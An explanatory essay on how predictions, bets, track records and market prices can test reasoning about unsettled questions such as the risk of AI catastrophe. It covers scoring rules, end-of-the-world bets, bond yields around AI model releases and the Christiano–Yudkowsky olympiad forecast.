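# Predictions, bets and track records as tests of reasoning about questions that cannot yet be settled

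## Why unsettled questions are hard to check

People often need an answer long before anyone can check whether it is right. This is true of whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe this century, and of many questions about wars, pandemics and the long-run effects of policy. Since people cannot yet check the answer, they check the person who gives it. They look at whether she will bet money on her claims, how her short-term forecasts turned out, and her record over the years. Economists, psychologists and forecasting researchers have argued about these checks for decades and have tested some of them.

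Suppose one informed person puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and another puts it at 0.1%. Real disagreements can be this large. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, described two groups whose estimates were 25% and 0.1%. A government that must decide this year how strictly to regulate AI companies needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth, but 2100 is more than seventy years away.

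Waiting until 2100 may provide little evidence about which forecast was better. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the person at 0.1% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.9%, and the person at 20% will have given it 80%. The result would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.25 (0.999 divided by 0.8). A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by a factor of 200, but might leave few people to make the comparison.

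### Four ways a question stays unsettled

An unsettled question is one whose answer nobody can observe by the time people need it, or ever. The simplest reason is that the date is far off. In 2022 Karger's institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and asked participants how likely it was that some disaster would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Experts in the relevant fields said 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, said 9%. Counting the deaths could settle the question, but too late to help anyone choosing between the two figures now.

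Vague terms can keep a question open even after its date has passed. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording with him, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%. There was no invasion that year, which makes 20% look like a good forecast and 80% a bad one, but the wording had covered both. Kent later drew up a chart that tied phrases to numbers ("probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points), but some of his colleagues laughed at it, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

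A forecast can be vague about the event as well as the odds. Karger's two groups gave similar probabilities, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 there would be AI systems that outdo humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. He acknowledged that the groups might still have had different things in mind.

Other questions concern a choice that nobody made. A government that closes schools in an epidemic can count the infections that follow, but not those that would have followed had the schools stayed open. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes how researchers tried rewarding people for predicting one another's answers when forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. The dispute over AI has the same problem as the school closures. If governments take strict precautions and no catastrophe comes, the person who put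 the risk at 20% can say the precautions worked, and the person who put it at 0.1% can say they were unnecessary, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

Some questions have a possible answer that would leave nobody alive to check it. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter probabilities, a user called jzima (2017) posted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* By October 2025 about 1,800 people had answered, and the site's combined forecast stood at 1%. The question closes on January 2, 2100. Nobody could record a yes, which distorts the forecasts as well as the record. Forecasters can collect points only if humanity survives, and in that case 0% was the best answer. Someone who cares only about points should therefore enter the lowest probability the site allows, whatever she believes. A companion question, on whether the population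 will fall by at least 10% in some five-year period before 2100, stood at 33%. Forecasters who are wrong about that question have a fair chance of finding out.

A single question can have all four defects, and human extinction through AI comes close. Better drafting cures only the vagueness.

### Scoring the questions that do settle

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is somewhat more likely than not might have a credence of 70%. A credence can be graded only if the question is resolvable, meaning that it has a date and a rule by which outsiders can determine the answer. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training language models as forecasters, supplies each question with the exact event, the source of the measurement and the date of resolution. To meet this standard, "Will it rain tomorrow?"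 could be rewritten as "Will the airport weather station record at least one millimetre of rain on Tuesday?"

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability once the outcome is known. Two widely used rules are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher (closer to zero) is better. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not.

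The reason for these formulas becomes clear when we ask what a forecaster gains by reporting a probability other than her own. Suppose her credence is 70%, but she considers saying 50% to be safe or 90% to sound decisive. The last two columns give the score she should expect from each answer, given her 70% credence.

| Stated probability | Brier if it rains | Brier if dry | Log if it rains | Log if dry | Expected Brier | Expected log |
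|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.25 | −0.76 |

Under both the Brier and log scores, a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, so the instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* warn the model that overconfidence and reflexive hedging will both worsen its score. The two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

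One outcome cannot show that 70% was the right probability of rain, since rain and dry weather are both compatible with it, but many outcomes can. A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match the frequencies, so that of a hundred events to which she gave 70%, about seventy happen. But a well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell wet days from dry ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. A track record, the scored history of someone's forecasts, therefore usually also includes a measure such as the Brier score, where lower is better. An average of 0.15 over two hundred questions would be some evidence of skill, because anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

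### From a good record to a trusted answer

None of these methods applies directly to the 20% and the 0.1%. People instead argue that a forecaster who does well on checkable questions reasons well, and that her answer to the unsettled question therefore deserves trust. This inference can fail in three ways. Her record may look better than it is because she or her admirers picked the good results. Her results may come from luck or easy questions and show little about her reasoning. And she may reason well about elections and oil prices yet have very little evidence to reason from about a machine that nobody has built.

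People also treat a poor track record as a reason to give someone's predictions less weight. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes this argument about Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to develop and popularise the worry about misaligned AI, and Yudkowsky has put the chance that it kills everyone at close to 100%. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build AI that would surpass human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. The post concludes from these and other cases that he tends to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. It recommends giving his estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

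By the post's own account, its examples are cherry-picked and a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. That matters a good deal, because a track record includes hits as well as misses, and someone who never makes a large claim will have no large misses to list. But his old forecasts bear more directly on his present one than old forecasts usually do, because his nanotechnology forecast was also of near-term doom from an emerging technology, and he held it with far more confidence than most people had.

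Different checks test different parts of this inference. A bet helps show whether a forecaster believes the number she states. If she doesn't, her results are not evidence about her beliefs. Good scores over many resolved questions establish that she does well on questions that can be checked. To infer from those scores that she reasons well, one has to know how strongly a correct prediction supports the theory behind it. A reader can also examine her reasoning directly.

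Trusting her answer about 2100 requires further evidence. Some can come from a near-term question, chosen because its answer would change people's view of the distant one. Some can come from research that compares forecasters' accuracy over short and long periods. Weighting experts by their answers to test questions also depends on skill carrying over from the test to the question that matters. A few scoring methods grade forecasters against one another instead of against outcomes, to try to grade the unsettled answer itself.

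### Bets, arguments and bare numbers

Some economists think willingness to bet is a better test than a forecaster's record, and that a claim deserves little attention if the person who makes it will not stake money on it. Bryan Caplan gave the harshest version at Econlib (2016), where he called people who don't bet knaves. At Econlib (2013) he had said more mildly that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right. Alex Tabarrok explained the reasoning most clearly in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), which he wrote after the statistician Nate Silver offered one of his critics a bet on that year's presidential election. A bet costs a bluffer more than it costs someone who means what he says, so willingness to bet is a signal of honest belief. One of Caplan's readers, James, added the moral argument that someone too unsure of a claim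 to risk a little of his own money on it is also too unsure to ask the state to restrict other people's freedom because of it.

The economist Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Bryan Caplan replied, in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that it taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. That may be a fair answer for elections, where Silver's bet would have paid out within days, but it is weaker for unsettled questions. Richard Hammer, a reader of Caplan's, doubted that a young field can produce claims definite enough to bet on, because its concepts are still fuzzy. A person may also decline to bet on extinction by 2100 simply because she could never collect her winnings.

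Yudkowsky himself, however, thinks readers should judge the argument and mostly ignore who made it. His essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* describes a causal chain in which true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists. But once a reader has the argument, the expert's belief adds no further evidence, or in symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

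He compares it with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and has a 90% chance of making the pavement slippery when it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and hearing that it is also night should not change her mind.

A track record is a kind of authority in this sense, so on Yudkowsky's account it should matter most to people who cannot follow the argument. The equation holds only if the reader understands the whole argument and the argument contains everything the expert relied on. He concedes that this never quite happens in practice, because good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, and their sense of whether a step is sound may rest on thirty years of experience that they cannot pass on. The case for or against an AI catastrophe has many such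 steps, so the forecaster's record matters more than the equation suggests.

The essay from AI as Normal Technology rejects probability estimates of extinction through AI as a basis for public policy. It argues that a probability carries no authority unless past cases or a reliable theory support it, and it finds neither for AI extinction. It does not object to such forecasts as academic work, and it accepts that private decision-makers may find them helpful. But it argues that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and a forecaster's hunch is not one.

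Karger would keep the numbers, though he does not claim that they are right. Participants in congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, he told Rodriguez and Harris, but they rarely say what probability they start from. With published figures, a newcomer can at least say whether she is more or less worried than the experts and point to what she thinks they missed. Researchers can also follow the figures over time, as economists have done with inflation expectations since the 1960s. Experts and superforecasters might both be wrong, he said, and nobody yet knows how to elicit good forecasts of very improbable events.

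## What a bet reveals about belief

In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, proposed a way to measure a person's credence from her choices. John Maynard Keynes had argued that most probabilities have no numerical value. Ramsey answered that beliefs guide action, so the odds at which someone will bet show how strongly she holds a belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory a few years later.

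### From odds to a credence

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Someone whose credence in rain is 70% expects the ticket to pay $70 on average, so she expects to gain by buying it for less or selling it for more. The price at which she switches from buyer to seller, divided by the payout, is her betting quotient, here 70/100. In terms of odds, she will risk up to $7 to win $3.

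She may be tempted to misstate what she thinks the ticket is worth. We can remove that temptation by having her name a price and then letting someone else decide whether she buys or sells at it. Suppose she thinks the ticket is worth $70. If she says $80, the other person can sell her one for $10 too much by her own estimate, and if she says $60, he can buy one from her for $10 too little. She therefore does best by stating what she believes, as a forecaster does under a proper scoring rule.

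Betting quotients must also be consistent with one another. Suppose someone has a credence of 60% that it will rain and 50% that it will stay dry. She should then consider it fair to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and $50 for one that pays $100 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends $110 and collects $100, so she loses $10 whatever the weather does. If her credences were 40% and 50%, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for $90 and collect $100. She is safe from a guaranteed loss in both cases only if her credences add up to 100%. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and similar examples yield the other rules of probability.

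The sure-loss argument tests whether a person's credences are consistent, not whether they are accurate. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance and its absence 80% is safe from a Dutch book, and so is someone who gives them 0.1% and 99.9%.

### The case for betting

Those two people can, however, bet against each other. Suppose a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is priced at $5. The person at 20% expects to gain $15 by buying it, and the person at 0.1% expects to gain $4.90 by selling it. If both mean what they say, and nothing else gets in the way, they should agree to the trade. The trade would show only that one person's credence is above 5% and the other's is below it.

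Advocates of betting think even this much is worth having. Tabarrok, who called a bet a tax on bullshit, points out in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that taxing something reduces its supply. People who expect to be challenged to bet will think more carefully before they speak.

A bet also forces the parties to say exactly what they disagree about. Cowen has suggested that anyone with a confident economic forecast should trade on it in the stock market. Caplan replied at Econlib with the example of a forecast that unemployment will fall to 4% by January 2022. Share prices may already reflect 4% unemployment, in which case the forecaster has no reason to buy shares. He couldn't use that as a reason to decline a bet on the unemployment rate itself.

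A bet leaves a record, but fear of public humiliation could keep people from betting. In his "Bettor's Oath" at Econlib, Caplan promises not to shame a losing opponent, because he thinks a person who bets and loses has more honour than one who only talks.

Caplan credits his conversion to the economist Robin Hanson. In the 1990s Hanson proposed markets on scientific disputes, where people would trade tickets that paid out if a claim proved true. Outsiders could see from the price how likely the traders thought the claim was, and an expert who believed the consensus was wrong could profit by trading against it. But someone eventually has to decide whether the claim was true, so a market on a question that cannot be settled would need some way to pay traders without knowing the outcome.

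### What else moves the odds

Ramsey considered betting an inexact measure of belief, because an extra dollar is worth less to people the more money they have, and because some people enjoy or dislike gambling itself. Thomas, one of Caplan's readers at Econlib, made the related point that willingness to bet depends on a person's tolerance for risk as well as her confidence.

Risk aversion can have a large effect on which bets a person accepts. Suppose a woman cares equally about every doubling of her wealth and is offered a bet of half her savings at even odds. She should refuse unless she is more than 63% confident of winning. At 60% she would make money on average, but the loss would hurt her more than the gain would help.

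A $20 bet is too small for anyone to worry about the risk, but it is also a cheap way to look sincere. A pundit who gains an audience by predicting disaster can afford to lose many such bets.

A bet may also serve as insurance. A homeowner who pays $1,000 for $300,000 of fire cover has a betting quotient of 0.33% on a fire, though she may think the chance is only 0.2%. She pays extra because the money would arrive when she needs it most. The forum post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes the economist Noah Smith making this objection to Tabarrok. The risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns, so outsiders cannot infer the bettor's belief from the bet alone. Tabarrok answers that most personal bets are too odd to hedge anything. He once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and no other asset depends on that. His answer works well for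 small, strange bets, but a bet on the future of AI may hedge a job or a portfolio of technology shares.

A ticket is also worth less the later it pays out. At a real interest rate of 5.5% a year, $100 due in thirteen years is worth about $50 today. Someone who is 80% sure of winning that $100 should pay about $40 for the ticket, and an observer who ignored interest would conclude that she was only 40% sure.

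The terms matter most when the probabilities are small. Suppose a person bets against an event she thinks has a 0.5% chance, but expects the judge to get the result wrong 2% of the time. By her own estimate, she has about a 2.5% chance of having to pay, five times her credence in the event. The person who drafted the terms may also know of a loophole, and an eager opponent may know something she doesn't. Ted Sanders, a reader of Caplan's, suspected that Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets. Even a clear win may be worth little if the loser cannot be found or has no money, and in many places private wagers are legally restricted or unenforceable.

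Some people don't like betting. An essay at Econlib compares demanding a bet to daring a boy to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him a coward when he refuses. He may be afraid, but he may also be polite or kind.

People have many innocent reasons to decline a bet, so a refusal is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose that 60% of sincere people and 90% of bluffers would turn down a certain bet, and that half of the people making the claim are bluffing. A refusal then raises the chance that a particular speaker is bluffing from 50% to 60%, while an acceptance lowers it to 20%. Caplan's charge that people who won't bet are knaves relies on refusal, the less informative of the two responses.

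### The end of the world at 5.5%

A pessimist who won a bet on human extinction could not collect, so when Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet, Caplan, the optimist, paid first (Caplan 2017). He gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI not aligned with human values has ended the world before January 1, 2030.

The unusually careful terms cover the discontinuation of the consumer price index and the death of either man. The world does not count as ended if any biological humans are still alive on Earth, so Caplan would win even if AI had killed 90% of people. He would also win if a human deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world. Caplan pointed out that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he could not collect in any of those cases.

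Doubling $100 in thirteen years requires a real return of about 5.5% a year. Whether the borrower gains depends on her credence in doom and on how much she prefers money now to money later, which economists express as a discount rate. At a rate of 2%, she values $100 in 2017 as much as $129 in 2030.

| Discount rate | Sum in 2030 worth $100 in 2017 to her | The borrower gains if she puts doom above |
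|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $200 | 0% |

A patient person would need a high credence in doom before 2030 to take Yudkowsky's side of the bet and borrow the money, while an impatient person would need hardly any. An observer who doesn't know the borrower's discount rate therefore learns very little about her credence from her acceptance.

In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner raised a deeper problem by asking how the bet differs from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If a bank will lend to the pessimist at a real rate of 2%, she should turn Caplan down even if she is 90% sure of doom. She would repay neither loan if the world ends, and if it survives she would owe the bank $129 instead of owing Caplan $200.

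The same reasoning applies to Caplan. If he had put the $100 in a savings account at 2%, he would have $129 if the world survived and nothing he could use if it did not. As long as he trusts Yudkowsky to pay, the bet is better than the account, however likely he thinks doom is. Caplan himself described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Yudkowsky warned readers that his side of the bet did not necessarily express a strong view about 2030. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the presidential election and one on a match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky wanted him to bet on the survival of the world.

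Greg Colbourn later took the same side on much worse terms. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) gives the stakes as $250 against $500, adjusted for inflation, with the same deadline. Because fewer than four years remained, Colbourn is borrowing at a real rate of around 20% a year. With a discount rate of 2%, he would need to put the probability of doom at about 46% to expect a gain. His acceptance is therefore better evidence of real alarm than Yudkowsky's, although $250 is still a small price for a public statement.

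Caplan adds that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thinks they obviously should. His argument has some force against people who are nearly certain that the end is close, but much less against someone who puts the risk at 20%. If she borrows $100 for ten years at a real rate of 5%, she will owe $163. A 20% chance that the world ends first lowers her expected repayment to $130, which is equivalent to a real rate of 2.7%. That might justify a slightly larger loan, but hardly heavy borrowing. She may also care more about preventing the disaster than about enjoying the time before it, and if she hopes to survive, she has reason to avoid financial ruin.

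A larger bet would require more trust. The lender will want the pessimist to set aside money as collateral, but then she cannot spend that money before the end.

Another reader, entirelyuseless, described a bet that avoids part of this trouble because people would be alive to collect. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI that is not aligned and the world survives it. If we ignore interest, Yudkowsky's acceptance suggests that he gave this outcome a chance of no more than about 1%. He could have thought that such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone, or that nobody would build one in his lifetime.

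### Betting on growth instead

People who disagree about the end of the world may also disagree about what will happen before it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI to transform the economy more gradually than Yudkowsky does. He offered Yudkowsky a bet based on a probability of more than 25% that automation would make the world economy grow by over 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045.

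If Christiano won, the world would be booming and money would still be useful. Yudkowsky expected a more sudden end, and his side would win when it became clear that too little time remained for four such years. Before 2045, he could therefore hardly collect until just before the end, when the money would do him little good. Christiano himself found this unsatisfying. Relaxing the deadline would have raised his probability but made Yudkowsky's side even harder to win. The two men had already published opposing forecasts about a mathematics olympiad, which had a fixed date.

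Caplan did make a bet on growth with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expected AI to change the world economy dramatically but was undecided whether the change would be good or bad. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the economy meets one of several tests of dramatic change in at least one year by the end of 2044. The bet depends on actual world output, even if official statistics are wrong. The terms leave Caplan to decide what the real figure was, so Karnofsky is trusting his opponent to rule against himself, perhaps twenty years later, if Karnofsky wins.

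### Interest rates as a bet on the future

A bet of a few hundred dollars between two bloggers may reveal little about what they believe. Investors in government bonds stake trillions and have to form some view of the next thirty years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore proposes looking for beliefs about AI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

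Their argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to put money aside today, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less and borrow more, lenders can charge more. A simplified version of the theory is

r ≈ ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in consumption, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the annual chance of extinction. The part of the formula without δ goes back to another paper by Ramsey, from 1928. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Raising growth to 10% lifts the rate to 11%, as does keeping growth at 2% and raising the risk of extinction to 8% a year.

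In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or the markets were badly underestimating it. A trader who thought the markets were wrong could bet on a rise in rates, but she would profit only if other investors came to agree with her while she could still spend the money. If extinction came as a surprise, investors would not have corrected the price beforehand, so she would not profit.

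Expecting either extinction or abundance would push interest rates up, so high rates would not show which one investors expected. The effect of extinction risk alone may also be small. A 20% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.3% a year, so it would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate. A 0.1% chance would add almost nothing. Ordinary economic news can move long-term rates by 0.3 points within weeks, so it is hard to tell from rates whether investors put the chance of extinction at 20% or 0.1%.

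Measuring how rates change when news about AI arrives avoids some of this noise. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined the yields on US government bonds, which are the annual returns the bonds offer their buyers, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted about six weeks after the release.

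To test whether chance could explain the fall in yields, they compared it with results for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. They also sorted the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved around each one. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. The clear falls in yields came around the 17. Within 15 trading days on either side of those releases, chance alone would produce results this extreme less than 1% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. A stricter method gave 3%, and over 30 trading days on either side it gave 12%, which is too high to rule out chance. Removing two or three well-chosen dates could also make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fell.

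So good news for AI progress coincided with lower interest rates, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for investors who expect a boom or fear extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, under that theory, the average release lowered the annual growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. Over thirty releases, the declines would total about 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of annual chance. Few investors can have started with estimates high enough to fall that far, which is a good reason to doubt the simple theory.

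Ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds would be equally worthless to investors after human extinction, so a change in the perceived risk of extinction alone should not change the ratio of their prices. For long-dated bonds, the ratio did change around the releases, which means that perceived extinction risk cannot fully explain the price movements.

Other economists have explained how rates could fall even if investors expect faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca that does not assume everyone shares the gains. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism, in which the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. Marginal Revolution's *Will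 transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If it brings new and better goods, a dollar might buy more satisfaction later than it does now, and people would have a reason to save.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron look at the government's budget. By official estimates, productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade would cost the United States $572 billion in revenue but reduce mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would raise revenue more than spending and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Kung and Paron concede that Congress might give the extra revenue away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

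The developer's identity may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) separates models that anyone can download from models that a company keeps on its own servers. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields fall around releases of closed models and rise around releases of open ones. A single belief about how soon powerful AI will arrive would not easily explain both movements.

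Caplan complained on his blog, Bet On It, that an investment portfolio is a bet on a tightly bundled set of questions. A government bond, for example, combines questions about growth, inflation, taxes and the distribution of wealth. The research makes it fairly likely that bond investors react to AI news, but it does not establish whether they expect a boom, a disappointment or a safer world.

Technology companies appear to be placing a more optimistic bet. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Spending on this scale suggests their managers expect rapid growth. It reveals little about whether they fear extinction, because a risk of 0.3%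 a year would barely change the expected return on a data centre that has to pay for itself within a decade.

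## How much a settled prediction tells about the theory behind it

A settled bet shows who won, but it can be hard to tell what the result implies about the theories behind it. People with different theories may have expected the same result, in which case it gives no reason to prefer one theory to another. Bayes' rule in probability can be used to calculate how far a result should move someone from one theory towards another.

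### Odds and bits

Suppose a person is deciding between two theories, A and B. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(outcome | A) / P(outcome | B)

Here P(outcome | A) is the probability the outcome would have if A were true. Statisticians call the fraction at the end the likelihood ratio. If the outcome had a probability of 60% under theory A and 30% under theory B, the ratio is 2. Someone who thought the theories equally likely should now consider A twice as likely as B.

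An outcome that doubles the odds of one theory against another supplies one bit of evidence. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 8 gives three bits and a ratio of 1 gives none. Bits from different outcomes add up if the outcomes are independent under each theory.

How much an event favors one theory over another depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the two theories gave it. If both gave it 99%, the event favors neither, however impressive the forecast looks. An event can also support a theory that gave it a low probability, if the rival theory gave it an even lower one.

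Moving someone from a 0.1% credence in an AI catastrophe to 20% takes about eight bits of evidence, because the odds have to rise from 1:999 to 1:4, a factor of about 250. One bit would move them only to 0.2%. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favour the lower forecast by a factor of 1.25, or about a third of a bit.

### A gold medal by 2025

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how AI would develop, and looked for questions on which their views led to different forecasts. One was whether AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a chance of at least 16%. Christiano first said less than 4%. Gold usually requires solving five problems, but he went through ten past olympiads, found that four were sometimes enough, and raised his figure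 to 8%.

In 2022 he published both forecasts and their terms. The terms required an AI system built before the contest to reach gold within the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The two men staked only their credibility.

Christiano reduced the credit he could lose by raising his probability of a gold from 4%. At 4%, a gold would have favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of four, or two bits. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky publicly state a figure above 16% if he wanted more credit for a gold, because Christiano would then get more credit if there was no gold. Yudkowsky kept his figure at 16%.

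| Outcome | Probability, Yudkowsky | Probability, Christiano | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | 2.00 for Yudkowsky | 1.00 |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 1.10 for Christiano | 0.13 |

Yudkowsky could gain one bit from an event he considered unlikely. Christiano would need nearly eight results without a gold, on separate questions like this one, to offset that gain. Neither man could expect to gain much from a single question. By Yudkowsky's own forecast, he had a 16% chance of gaining 1 bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bits, so his expected gain was about 0.05 bits. He would need about twenty such questions to expect a gain of one bit.

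Christiano had made a similar point during the argument. If he gave each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12%, and none happened, the results would favour Christiano by a factor of two. If exactly one happened, they would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6.

### Should observers double Yudkowsky's weight?

When Christiano published the terms, he said that an observer who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight otherwise.

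He explained that weights of this kind behave like money in a betting market. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 credits, the market price of a gold is 12%, and each bets the share of his credits that makes his wealth grow fastest by his own estimates. Christiano stakes 333 credits against a gold, and Yudkowsky stakes 45 on one. If there is a gold, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 credits and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If there isn't, Christiano has 1,045 and Yudkowsky 955.

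A reader objected that doubling was far too strong, especially since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the olympiad question. The reader would have used a factor of about 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 otherwise. Christiano replied that the original numbers were right for a true mixture of experts, but he agreed that they were unreasonable as advice and moved them to a footnote.

To put the reader's objection into the formula, suppose an observer thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the men's theories of AI progress imply 16% and 8%. If they don't, the theories have no bearing on the olympiad, and both should give 12%. The probability of a gold on Yudkowsky's theory is then 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 12% = 12.8%, and on Christiano's it is 11.2%. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.14, and the evidence from 1 bit to about 0.19. To get the reader's factor of 1.05, the observer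 would have to think there was only about a 7% chance that the theories had any bearing on the olympiad.

The difference affects how likely an observer should think catastrophe is. Suppose one theory implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and the other implies 10%. If she considers the theories equally likely, her estimate is 50%. A full bit of evidence for the first theory raises her estimate to 63%, while 0.19 bits raises it to 53%.

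### What happened in 2025

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental language models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. After OpenAI's announcement, the probability of a yes on the prediction market Manifold jumped to 93%. One reader of the forecasts thought the announcement did not yet meet the terms. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had required only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky won on that wording.

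Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the AI models' medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad showed little about progress in AI, because the problems were so uneven in difficulty. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where 25 is medium and 50 is what he calls brutal. He rated five of the 2025 problems 25 or lower and the sixth 50. The models solved the first five and failed on the sixth.

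Earlier systems had already solved harder problems. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty, and in May 2025 another Google model solved one rated 30 from the American national contest. The olympiad therefore had no problem in the difficulty range that would have revealed a new ability. Epoch AI does credit the models with greater reliability, since they had one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

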